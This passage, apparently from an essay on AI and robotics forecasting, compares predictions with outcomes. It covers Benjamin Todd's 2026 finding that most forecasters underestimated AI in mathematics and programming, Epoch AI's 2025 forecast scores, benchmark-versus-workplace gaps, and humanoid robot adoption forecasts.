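Finally, the people who score forecasts often have a stake in the result. The organisers of Japan's national surveys chose the topics whose success they later reported. Brooks runs Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots. He contrasts these robots, which work without remote operators, with Waymo's cars. He would benefit if investors preferred such machines to humanoids. But he knows more about selling robots than almost any of his critics, and he leaves the original wording of his forecasts online for anyone to check.

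### Forecasts that were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reached a very different conclusion from most reviews. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world politics, were among those who most underestimated AI. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took six to 18.

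The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. Todd himself had given only a 7 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

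He was also wrong about FrontierMath, a set of very hard math questions. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 percent by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September 2026. Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 percent for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7 percent. Their one clear miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62 percent and AI scored 82 percent. So "almost everyone" slightly overstates it for 2025, and much of the surprise came in 2026.

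Success on tests may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of how long a task AI can complete with 80 percent reliability. Estimates extrapolated from test results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. This doesn't overturn Todd's conclusion, because he also found that revenue had grown faster than most people forecast, and revenue doesn't measure test performance. But a forecast that is too low for test results can still be too high for ordinary work.

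Todd's most detailed cases are about mathematics, programming and revenue, and his conclusion doesn't carry over to physical work as a whole. Sceptics underestimated driverless taxis and running robots. But the researchers surveyed in 2016 were too optimistic about how soon robots would fold laundry and build Lego sets, and even Brooks was too optimistic about how soon they would help old people.

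Humanoid companies are now making much bolder forecasts than his. Brooks cites a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10 percent of American households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots. Manufacturers shipped roughly 38,000 worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, mostly to customers other than households.
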